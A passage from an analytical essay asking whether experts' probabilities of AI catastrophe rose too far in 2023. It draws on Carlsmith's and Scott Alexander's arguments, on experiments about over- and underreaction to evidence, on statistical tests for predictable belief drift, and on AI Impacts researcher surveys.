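Carlsmith has since explained why he thought 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2070. Since 5% is about 8% of 65%, he was implying a 92% chance that things would be fine if such systems did exist. But when he imagined actually facing a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more than 8% worried. His argument relied on an inconsistency between two things he already believed rather than on any news.

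Under the rule, he could have given at most a 50% chance, in 2021, to ever doubling his estimate, and he doubled it in about a year. He says the evidence from that year may have been worrying enough to justify the change, or he may just have been wrong before.

He thinks his gut had not caught up with his explicit beliefs. He knew about scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power and training data, and he expected rapid progress. The latest models still surprised him when he tried them. In April 2023 he opened a paper in which 25 AI agents, placed in an environment like the computer game The Sims, organised a Valentine's Day party. He noticed himself becoming more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation. But months earlier he had agreed with a friend that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, so the paper should hardly have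 changed his view.

This kind of error can produce far more drift than Lena's. Carlsmith returns to his imagined person who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Suppose she says, without really picturing it, that her p(doom) would be 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate today is then 18%. But if she would in fact be at 50% on meeting the scary model, her average later estimate is 42%. She should expect a rise of 24 points, whereas Lena should expect a fall of less than one. Most of the drift in Carlsmith's example comes from the person misjudging how she will respond to evidence, which Lena gets right even though she is wrong about the level.

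The later, more frightened reaction may not be the right one, since Carlsmith knows that gut reactions can be skittish. He still mostly tries to trust his future self, who will have seen more, whether that self is more worried or less. If he one day meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he wants to treat that as evidence that he is too worried now. But he also points out how quickly people get used to things. When a machine finally does what they once feared, their everyday lives are the same as before, and it no longer feels like the thing they had in mind. A decline in worry after 2023 could therefore come from reassuring evidence or from habituation, and the person concerned might not know which.

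Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. His example is the sceptic David Thorstad, who once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with this estimate should have given herself at most a one in a million chance of later thinking that 20% was right. If she did come to think so, Carlsmith believes it would be a mistake to hold the new estimate down on the grounds that she surely hasn't seen evidence strong enough to justify the change. The old figure may simply have been far too low, and she probably never thought carefully about what her later estimates might be. He suspects, though, that people usually resist changing their minds more out of embarrassment and concern for status than out of respect for probability theory.

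Anyone who gives in to this temptation will produce a misleading record. They may repeat their old figure for years, which looks like stability, or raise it by a point or two at a time, which looks like a careful response to a run of mildly bad news. If 5% really was too low, Carlsmith was right to abandon it at once, even though his abrupt doubling looks worse in the record.

This is one man's account of his own thinking, and he worked on AI risk among people who were worried about it. It shows that an estimate can rise a lot because someone thinks harder. It is unclear how much of the 2023 rise happened this way, since most people who raised their estimates that spring had just seen something startling.

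### The case against learning from dramatic events

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people revise their beliefs far too much when something shocking happens that they should have known was possible.

Alexander starts with whether COVID leaked from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic you were evenly divided between two theories, one putting the chance of a pandemic from a lab leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%, so your overall estimate was about 21%. If COVID was a lab leak, your credence in the first theory should rise to 76%, and your estimate for the next decade to 27.5%. If it wasn't, your estimate should fall to about 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also want to ban it at 20%, so he concludes that the answer matters much less than people think.

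He says the same of the attacks of 11 September 2001. By his account, terrorist attacks continued at about the same rate afterwards. An analyst who had studied their frequency could have predicted an enormous one every fifty years or so, and would have had no reason to change her mind when one happened. The US government hadn't expected one and, he argues, went to the opposite extreme, seeing terrorist plots everywhere, including in Iraq.

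His most personal example is about effective altruism, a movement he belongs to. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a prominent supporter, people told the movement to call out deceptive chief executives early, even without proof, and to insist on strong boards. A year later, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and quickly lost the fight that followed. The lesson then seemed to be that the movement should never accuse a chief executive without proof and should beware of strong boards. Anyone who fully adopted each new lesson would keep alternating between opposite mistakes.

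If people treat AI news in this way, their estimates will move differently from Lena's, because she overreacted only once and then weighed everything correctly. A habitual overreactor would raise their estimate sharply in March 2023, lower it too far when a frightening prediction failed, and raise it sharply again at the next alarming demonstration. Their 2026 estimate could be well above or well below their 2023 one, depending on the date of the last headline. Habitual overreaction would produce too much movement in both directions, which comparing estimates from only two dates can easily miss.

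Alexander was not writing about p(doom), and the exceptions he lists to his argument may apply to the 2023 rise. A dramatic event can show that your whole model of a subject was wrong. Some events seemed so unlikely beforehand that a single occurrence calls for a big change of mind. You can also sometimes learn how a thing works from one observation, as when a spouse cheats at the first opportunity. Bengio, who had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, could reasonably claim one of these exceptions, as could somebody who had never thought about the subject and had no estimate to revise.

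People who had followed AI for years and expected it to improve have less of an excuse for changing their estimates sharply. About these people, Alexander and Carlsmith agree more than they seem to. Both think a predictable event should barely change your estimate, and that you should have thought it through beforehand. Alexander's examples are mostly of people who were too alarmed afterwards, while Carlsmith thinks he was too calm before. If Nadia fully expected something like GPT-4, her estimates of 2% and 15% can't both have been reasonable, but we can't tell from GPT-4's release which one to reject.

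Alexander adds that dramatic events matter more for coordination than for belief. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse in their industry before the allegations against the producer Harvey Weinstein became public, but the publicity let everyone who wanted to act see that others would join in. GPT-4 may have done something similar for people already worried about AI, by making it a good moment to sign a letter. When that moment passed, some of them may have gone quiet. Public alarm could therefore rise and fall while private estimates stayed the same.

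### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Carlsmith's gut feeling changed too little until he saw the machine, while the public Alexander describes reacts too much to whatever it has just seen. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) offer an explanation for both mistakes in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. People can often tell which way a piece of news should move their estimate but not how far, so they react moderately, which is too much if the evidence is weak and too little if it is strong.

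To test this, the three economists ran an online experiment with 500 people. A computer chose a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability and drew a card from it. The participants knew how many spades and diamonds each deck contained, saw the card's suit, and estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. For example, if 64% of the green deck and 36% of the purple deck are spades, a spade should raise the probability of green from 50% to 64%. The economists varied the proportions to produce 16 strengths of evidence, from almost worthless to nearly conclusive.

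Participants treated the weakest cards as having more than twice their actual strength, and the strongest as having about two-thirds of their actual strength. They overreacted to cards below about 64% and underreacted to cards above it. A 64% card is roughly 1.8 times as likely to come from one deck as from the other. Earlier experiments of this type had mostly found underreaction, but they had not tested evidence weaker than 60%. When the two decks were identical, 96% of those asked answered exactly 50%, so participants were not moving their estimates just to seem responsive.

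Cards are artificial, so the economists also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. The fans changed their estimates too much after first-quarter baskets, which have little effect on the chance of winning, and too little after fourth-quarter baskets, which can have a large effect.

In betting and financial markets nobody knows the correct probability, so Augenblick and colleagues used an indirect measure. They summed the squared changes in a probability, called this total movement, and compared it with the fall in uncertainty, where a probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule the two are equal on average, because a change of mind should reflect something learned. A probability that rises three points and then falls back three adds movement but does not reduce uncertainty.

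They applied this to about 260,000 sporting events and to options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, from 1996 to 2018. Prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch came about ten days before expiry. The pattern evidently persists even when people have experience and money at stake, although it weakened in the card experiment as participants got more practice.

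Because 2100 is so far off, most AI news probably tells us little about the final outcome, much like news about a share price months before an option expires, and people are likely to make too much of it. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) gives further grounds for suspecting overreaction. In its model, people simplify a situation by focusing on whatever catches their attention, and they overreact when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which fairly describes forecasting AI catastrophe.

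But GPT-4 may not have been ordinary news. The card players' average behaviour fits a simple formula. If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is on one hypothesis than on the other, people act as though its strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

Suppose that Nadia starts at 2% and reacts as this formula predicts. If the news of 2023 was a single piece of evidence, 8.6 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, it warranted a rise to 15%, but she would treat it as only 4.8 times as likely and stop at 9%. If the news was instead twenty independent pieces of evidence, such as a resignation, a letter or an odd conversation with a chatbot, each only 1.05 times as likely in the catastrophic world, it warranted a rise to about 5%, but she would overrate each piece and reach nearly 11%.

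These figures are only illustrations. No one in the two card experiments started from a probability below 25%, and participants gave several cards shown together less weight than a single card of the same total strength, which would reduce the 11%. Individuals also varied widely around the average. We are discussing Nadia because her estimate jumped so far, and the people whose estimates move most on a given piece of evidence are more likely than others to have overreacted.

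So the likely direction of the error depends on what GPT-4 was evidence about, and how strong that evidence was. It was probably strong evidence about how soon human-level AI would arrive. For someone who already thought that it would almost certainly arrive by 2100, this was only weak evidence about catastrophe by that date, and the experiments suggest that she would have overreacted. For someone who had doubted that it would arrive this century, the same evidence was much stronger, and she may have raised her estimate too little. Even then, her estimate would not rise to the right level by itself. If she were at 12% and her evidence warranted 20%, checking for Lena's warning sign would raise her estimate, on average, to only 12.5%.

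The theory also assumes that people know whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimates. GPT-4 was more capable than its predecessors, which worried many people, but it could also discuss ethics sensibly and usually did what users asked, which reassured others. Augenblick and his coauthors expect people to react too little when they are unsure of the direction.

Different people's errors don't cancel out when everyone pays attention to the same feature of the news. If most people judged GPT-4 mainly by how well it talked, their estimates would have been wrong in the same direction, and averaging them would not have removed the mistake.

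## Statistical tests for drift and the data they need

A statistician can look for overreaction without deciding what GPT-4 was evidence for. If many people raised their estimates too far in 2023, information available that year, such as the size of each person's increase, should help predict how their estimates changed afterwards. Several tests check for this predictability, and they differ mainly in the information they use to make the prediction.

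### One condition, many tests

Write p₀ for a person's estimate today and p₁ for her next one. If her estimates are a martingale, the expected change, p₁ − p₀, is zero given everything known today. Now take any quantity f that is already fixed today, such as her current estimate, her last change or her age. Multiplying the change by a known number can't make its expected value anything other than zero, so

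E[f × (p₁ − p₀)] = 0

Econometricians call f an *instrument*. To run a test, they calculate f × (p₁ − p₀) for many changes and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

The simplest choice is to set f to 1 for everybody, which tests whether estimates rise or fall on average. Another is the current estimate. *Martingale Score* (2025), a paper on how language models reason, fits a straight line relating each change in belief to the belief before it. For a Bayesian, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper treats as entrenchment. For the 2023 rise, the obvious choice for f is the person's previous change in estimate.

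Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, warn that a researcher who tries enough variables as instruments is bound to find one that seems to predict forecasters' errors. With twenty independent instruments that have no predictive power, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 64%. Anyone testing the 2023 rise should therefore choose the instrument before looking at the later estimates and have a reason for the choice.

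### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin (2019) prove in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that movement (the sum of squared changes) equals, on average, the reduction in uncertainty, where uncertainty is p(1 − p). Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler use this result to compare movement with uncertainty in betting markets.

For a single change from p₀ to p₁, the difference between the two is

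(p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)] = (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁)

The left-hand side is movement minus uncertainty reduction, which is called *excess movement*. The right-hand side is a known number, 2p₀ − 1, multiplied by a change whose expected value is zero. Excess movement is therefore zero on average for each change, and so for any series of changes.

In their example, you toss two fair coins one after the other and estimate the probability that both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, your estimate falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it lands heads, your estimate rises to 50%, and the second toss takes it to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 plus 1/4, or 5/16. Each case has a probability of one half, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals your initial uncertainty of 25% × 75%. The movement in a single run can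 be more or less than the initial uncertainty, but other experiments that begin at 25% and end in certainty must have the same average.

A person's beliefs move too much if she keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, and too little if she becomes very sure with hardly any changes. We can judge this without knowing what she read or how she should have interpreted it, which is a great advantage for a subject like AI catastrophe, where people disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

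Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Researchers had recruited the forecasters through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The forecasters' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. About 64% of them had excess movement, and those with a lot of it in the first half of a year tended to have a lot in the second half, so it seems to be a fairly stable trait. Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the result, because the error in reported estimates near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points to produce this much excess.

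Markets did better. On Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other, prices during nearly 300,000 sporting events moved 4.6% more than they should have, or 1.2% more when very small trades were excluded. Total movement close to the right amount can still hide the early overreaction and late underreaction that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found.

A calibration test would miss some of these mistakes. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence, but interprets that piece correctly. Her estimates go up and down forever, yet she is perfectly calibrated, because events she gives a 75% chance happen 75% of the time. Comparing her successive estimates reveals the mistake.

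### Can one person's record be enough?

In principle, a single sequence of estimates can move too much to be credible. Someone who starts at 50% has an initial uncertainty of 0.25, so if she updates as a Bayesian, her total movement can't exceed 0.25 on average. If she had more than a 5% chance of moving by 5 or more, that would push the average above 0.25. We can therefore reject Bayesian updating at the 5% level if her total movement reaches 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by also limiting how much movement can vary, and they suspect from numerical work that the true value is nearer 1.31. For someone who starts at 10%, the simple cutoff is 1.8 and the improved one is 1.64.

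For Nadia, who started at 2%, the simple method gives a cutoff of about 0.39. Her jump to 15% contributes only 0.017, so the test would not reject her until she had made 24 such jumps back and forth. The limit p/q is stricter for a single large jump, since a rise from 2% to 40% has a probability of at most 5%. Neither test comes close to showing that someone who went from 2% to 15% reasoned badly.

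No single sequence of estimates can show that somebody changed their estimate too little. For example, suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and initially has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without one. If he never makes a gaffe, a sensible observer's estimate that he will win rises to 100% in many tiny steps, whose squares add up to almost nothing. A person's estimate that humanity will survive the century may similarly rise a little with every safe year.

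Augenblick and Rabin combine many sequences and test whether their average excess movement is zero. The number of changes is a poor measure of whether there are enough data, because the winning politician's campaign could supply thousands of changes, all in the same direction. Based on simulations, they instead recommend using the test only when total movement across all the sequences is at least 3.

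People with low estimates take a long time to reach a total movement of 3. Suppose someone gives 5% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2026. Her movement is the sum of her squared changes, 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.0325. A researcher would need 93 independent sequences like hers to reach 3.

The method also requires probabilities, but many people who became alarmed in 2023 revised the date at which they expected human-level AI. Expected dates have no comparable limit on how far they can move. A change from forty years to ten might be enormous or ordinary, depending on the range of dates a person considered possible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some Bayesian. To test changes in an expected date, we would also need to know how uncertain the person was about it.

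### Why a rise that fades can look better than one that lasts

The person who went from 5% to 20% and then to 10% ended less certain than she started, because 10% is closer to 50% than 5% is. Her uncertainty rose from 0.0475 to 0.09, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.0425. Her excess movement is 0.0325 + 0.0425, or 0.075. The table below compares her with three other invented people who made the same jump in 2023.

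| Estimates in 2022, 2023 and 2026 | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 35% | 0.0450 | −0.1800 | 0.2250 |
| 5%, 20%, 20% | 0.0225 | −0.1125 | 0.1350 |
| 5%, 20%, 10% | 0.0325 | −0.0425 | 0.0750 |
| 5%, 20%, 5% | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0450 |

The last person, who ended up back where she started, has the lowest excess movement of the four, though someone who thinks 2023 was a panic would presumably be most suspicious of her.

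This happens because the factor 2p₀ − 1 is negative whenever the current estimate is below 50%, so every rise from a low estimate adds to excess movement and every fall subtracts from it. In the sequence that ends at 10%, the rise contributes +0.135 and the fall −0.060. In effect, the statistic measures how strongly estimates revert towards 50%. With only the figures for 2023 and 2026, a steady decline across many people would look like too little movement, which Augenblick and Rabin associate with underreaction and confirmation bias. The factor is zero at 50%, so the test can't detect any error in a change that starts there.

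They acknowledge this limitation and compare their method with others in simulations. Each simulated dataset has 100 sequences, in which forecasters start from 50% and receive a long series of signals, each right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test rejected Bayesian updating at the 5% level. The serial-correlation test compares each change in a forecast with the one before it.

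| Simulated forecasters | Excess movement | Serial correlation | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no mistakes | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Overreact to every signal | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Underreact to every signal | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Start at 60% when 50% is correct, then update correctly | 6% | 6% | 52% |

Excess movement is by far the best of the three tests at finding habitual overreaction, like that of Scott Alexander's public. But it is useless for the person in the last row, who, like Lena, overreacted only once. Testing whether estimates fall on average works about half the time, and only because these simulated sequences continue until the truth is almost certain. Augenblick and Rabin say the excess-movement test's failure here may be an advantage, since researchers are often more interested in flawed reasoning than in bad starting points, but the critics of 2023 are interested in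 the starting point.

### Rises followed by falls

The test that fits the accusation best takes people who raised their estimates in 2023 and checks whether those estimates later fell. This requires at least three figures from each person: one from before the rise, one from 2023 and one from afterwards. With people whose estimates rose by different amounts, we can fit a straight line:

later change = a + b × (change in 2023)

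If b is −0.2, a person whose estimate rose ten points more than another person's later saw it fall two points relative to the other's, on average. Under the martingale property, b should average zero. A negative b suggests that people whose estimates rose more had overreacted more, and a positive b suggests that people were raising their estimates in stages and had not finished.

The constant a absorbs news that changes everybody's estimate by the same number of points, but real news doesn't do this. If reassuring news divides everyone's odds of catastrophe by three, a person at 20% falls about 12 points, to 7.7%, while a person at 5% falls about 3 points, to 1.7%. Since people who jumped in 2023 generally ended up with higher estimates than people who didn't, b would be negative even if nobody had overreacted. If alarming news doubled everyone's odds instead, the person at 20% would gain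 13 points and the person at 5% fewer than 5, so b would tend to be positive. These effects balance out across many unrelated questions, but on one question the sign of b may depend mostly on whether the news was reassuring or alarming.

Another problem is that ordinary tests of correlation assume roughly constant chance variation. People near zero can't move down by much, so their changes are small, while someone at 40% may move by 20 points. When Augenblick and Rabin tried the standard version on 100 sequences from simulated forecasters who made no mistakes, it wrongly rejected Bayesian updating 67% of the time. The serial-correlation test in the table above corrects for unequal variation, which solves most of the problem.

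The researcher must also decide how long a period is. If people calmed down within three months, comparing a figure from June 2023 with one from 2026 would mix that correction with three years of other news. If they calmed down gradually, comparing June with September would miss most of the correction. Augenblick and Rabin count having to choose a period as a disadvantage of serial-correlation tests, though they expect these tests to do better than the excess-movement test where people overreact to a signal and correct themselves in the next period. Random error in the 2023 figure would also make b negative, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies both kinds of test to AI agents, corrects for noise because noise biases both tests in the same direction.

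### What economists found in forecast revisions

Economists have looked for predictable revisions since the 1980s, mostly in forecasts of growth, inflation and energy use. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf examined about 1,200 successive adjustments by four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They showed that adjustments to forecasts of one event should fluctuate randomly if forecasters are rational. Most earlier studies had compared forecasts of different events, but Nordhaus argued in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1985) that following successive forecasts of one event can give a more powerful test.

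In the published version of that paper, Nordhaus (1987) calls a forecast weakly efficient if past revisions don't help to predict either later revisions or the final error. Of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, 50 showed a positive correlation between successive revisions. When these forecasters raised a forecast, they tended to raise it again, apparently because they had not raised it enough the first time. Critics of the 2023 rise predict the opposite, that upward revisions will tend to reverse.

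A related method uses the final outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko fit the line

outcome − forecast = c + β × (latest revision of the forecast)

A positive β means that forecasters underreacted, because the outcome tends to be higher still after they raise their forecast, while a negative β means they overreacted. For the average inflation forecast of American professionals from 1969 to 2010, β was 1.23 (standard error 0.50), so when the average forecast rose by one point, inflation later exceeded the new forecast by about 1.2 points on average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko calculate that forecasters were either giving new information less than half the weight it deserved or updating only every six or seven months.

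The economists found an exception that may be relevant to ChatGPT. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, forecasters in the United States and elsewhere revised their forecasts without the usual delay. The economists suggest that people take in new information faster when a shock is large and impossible to miss. ChatGPT was also hard to miss, so the usual pattern of gradual revision may be a poor guide to 2023. That makes underreaction less likely, but it isn't evidence of overreaction.

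The results also depend on whether a researcher studies individuals or their average. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) used the same regression and found that individual forecasters typically overreact while the consensus forecast underreacts. An average can move more slowly than its members if news reaches them at different times. If ten people start at 5%, and each month two more of them read a report and correctly go straight to 15%, the average rises by two points a month for five months. Anyone who noticed the first few rises could have predicted the next, although no individual's change was predictable from her own record.

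Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, found this contrast in almost 190,000 individual forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries, with average forecasts much more sluggish than individual ones. At the shortest forecast horizons, a one-point revision in the average forecast over three months was typically followed by another of about 0.4 points in the same direction over the next three. They chose three months because some forecasters update only quarterly, and a shorter interval would have included many revisions of exactly zero. People restate a p(doom) far less often than quarterly, so a test of those estimates would need a longer interval.

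A test of the 2023 rise should track individuals' estimates. If a group's average p(doom) kept climbing after 2023, that could mean only that some members were slow to notice ChatGPT. If the average stayed flat, some members could have been lowering their estimates after overreacting while others, reacting late, raised theirs.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression can't be used on AI catastrophe, because there is no outcome to put on the left-hand side. Entering a zero because catastrophe hasn't happened yet would be a mistake. Every estimate above zero would then count as too high, and the people who had raised theirs most would usually have the largest errors, whether or not they had overreacted. Nordhaus's test compares one revision with the next, so it requires no outcomes. Dovern and colleagues point out this advantage and note that the two methods are equivalent tests of whether forecasts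 are efficient.

### How many sequences would be enough?

Even with the right test, a researcher needs enough data to distinguish a small average fall from chance. Lena overreacted substantially, estimating 20% when 12% was warranted, but the warning sign lowers her estimate by only 0.82 points on average. In a single sequence, her estimate goes to either 33.3% or 7.7%. These outcomes have a standard deviation of about 12.75 points, more than fifteen times the average fall.

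Averaging many independent sequences reduces the chance variation. With n of them, the standard error of the average, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is 12.75 divided by the square root of n. Researchers usually want an effect of at least two standard errors. So

n = (2 × 12.75 / 0.82)² ≈ 970

This means 970 forecasters like Lena, each eight points too high and each working on a separate question with its own warning sign. Nadia's nine-point overreaction would need about 990 forecasters, given her slightly less informative safety test.

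These numbers are optimistic, because if the expected effect is exactly two standard errors, the observed effect will be smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding Lena's overreaction at the usual 5% level, the researcher would need about 1,900 sequences.

The test needs far fewer sequences when the evidence is more informative. If each forecaster checked five independent signs instead of one, the expected fall would be about 3.6 points, and about 170 sequences would be enough to reach two standard errors. If every question were settled for certain, the expected fall would be the full eight points, and 66 sequences would be enough. Overreaction is therefore much easier to detect on resolved questions than on questions where people have received only a few years of ambiguous news.

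A test for drift can still work when some of a person's intermediate estimates are missing. If Lena updates every month and publishes once a year, her published estimates are still a martingale, since each equals her expectation of the next. This assumes that her current estimate doesn't influence when she publishes. Augenblick and Rabin show that their equality holds even with such selective reporting if the researcher knows the final outcome and adds it to the end of the sequence, but for AI catastrophe the outcome isn't yet known.

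Surveying more people about the same catastrophe doesn't make up for having too few events, because the same news moves all their estimates. Augenblick and Rabin had thousands of forecasters, but they also had 291 events, and they adjusted their standard errors to account for the news that forecasters of the same event shared.

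## What repeated surveys and forecasting panels show

The test for rises followed by falls needs three estimates from each person, but most surveys of opinion about AI risk use a new group every time. A *panel* surveys the same people each time, while a *repeated survey* takes a fresh sample from the same population, such as authors at the leading AI conferences, and can miss changes in individual people's estimates.

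Suppose every AI researcher put the risk at 5% in 2022. Half of them rose to 15% in 2023 and returned to 5% in 2024, while the other half stayed at 5% until 2024, then rose to 15%. A repeated survey would show averages of 5%, 10% and 10%, which looks like a moderate rise that lasted. A panel that followed the same people would show that everyone who rose in 2023 had returned to 5% by 2024. Repeated surveys can therefore test only whether the average drifts, and only if the samples are similar enough to compare.

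### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace surveys AI researchers. For the first survey, in 2016, she and her coauthors wrote to everyone who had published at two leading conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers they contacted replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers two larger surveys. One ran from June to August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and had 738 participants. The other ran in October 2023, after GPT-4 and both open letters, and had 2,778.

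The survey questions barely changed between 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a few changes since 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* says almost all the questions are identical to those in both earlier surveys.

One question went to every participant. It asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers for the worst outcome were as follows.

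| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share of people giving at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The best survey of the period does not show the 2023 rise. The median stayed at its 2016 level, and the mean fell by more than a third. The fall from 48% to 38% is more than four standard errors for samples of these sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

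A change in who took part is a more plausible explanation. In 2023 Grace and her coauthors added researchers from four more publication venues, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. Completion rates also differed, with 73% of participants finishing the survey in 2022 and 95% in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 were mostly unworried about AI, that year's mean was too high and the true fall was smaller than the surveys show.

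The question is also conditional on high-level machine intelligence arriving, so the answers don't capture the added worry of someone who learned from GPT-4 that it was more likely to arrive. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. Fourteen months later the date was 2047, though it had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. They seem to have treated the news between the two surveys as evidence about when advanced AI would come, and very little as evidence that it would end badly.

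These results don't rule out that the people who sounded the alarm in 2023 had changed their minds. If one researcher in twenty had raised their estimate by twenty points, the average would have risen by only one point, and a small fall among the rest would have hidden it. Someone could also have raised their estimate sharply in April and lowered it again by October. But anyone who claims that AI researchers as a whole overreacted about catastrophe in 2023 first needs evidence that the group's estimates rose.

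Some of their attitudes had changed earlier. The share who thought society should give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and was 70% in 2023.

A 2019 survey shows how much these medians can vary for no obvious reason. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a different team asked authors from the same two conferences the same question about long-run outcomes, but with a slightly different explanation of the kind of machine it meant. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The medians for 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 are thus 5%, 2%, 5% and 5%. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, but a difference between the samples or the instructions seems at least as likely.

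### How a median can double

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports answers to a more direct question about the probability that advances in AI will wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. In 2023, the median answer among 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

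AI researchers' median p(doom) doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. The median probably moved so much more because respondents tend to give round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this question gave 10% or more. If four more people in every hundred had said 10% instead of 5%, the share would have been 51% and the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points.

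The figures for "extremely bad" outcomes are evidence of this clustering. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Presumably most of these said exactly 5%. When so many people give the same number, the median can stay the same even as opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points, but the median didn't change.

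Between 2023 and 2024, a smaller shift in responses had a much larger effect on the median. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three wordings of the extinction question. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, while the corresponding figure for 2023 works out at about 46.5%. This increase of four or five points took the share past 50%, which raised the median to at least 10%. The increase is between two and three standard errors, so opinion in the sample probably did shift, but by much less than a factor of two.

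A median can even double within a single survey. One of the other wordings in 2023 asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". That is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be lower or the same. Yet 51% of those who received this wording gave at least 10%, which made their median 10%, twice the median for the broader event. (Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have been incoherent.)

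The means also depend on wording. In the same survey, participants asked the direct question gave a mean of 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and disempowerment. Perhaps dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds people of the good ones. The seven-point gap between two questions asked in the same month is more than three times the change from 2023 to 2024.

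If every researcher had made Lena's mistake, the average fall after her warning sign would be less than one point, too small to distinguish from the effects of differences in wording and sampling. The mean instead rose, which does not fit the idea that researchers overreacted in 2023 and then recovered. The rise doesn't rule that out either, because a year of alarming news could have raised everyone's estimates by more than the recovery lowered them.

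The forecast dates have also kept getting earlier. Portfolio reports that researchers in 2024 saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than the 2023 estimate. If researchers had moved the date too far after ChatGPT, we might expect them to move it back. But two revisions in the same direction don't show that individuals were slow to update, because an average can move gradually even when individuals aren't slow to update, as it did among the economic forecasters.

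### Who answers

The response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

With a 10% response rate, a small change in who replies can look like a change of opinion. Suppose that in both 2023 and 2024, 46.5% of all the researchers invited would have put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. If 11% of these more worried researchers replied in 2024 and 9.2% of the others did, the more worried would make up 51% of the replies. That would produce the entire increase even if no researcher changed their mind.

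Grace addresses selection bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She explains that the invitation describes the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and offers payment to attract people who have no particular interest in risk. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts did not create that figure.

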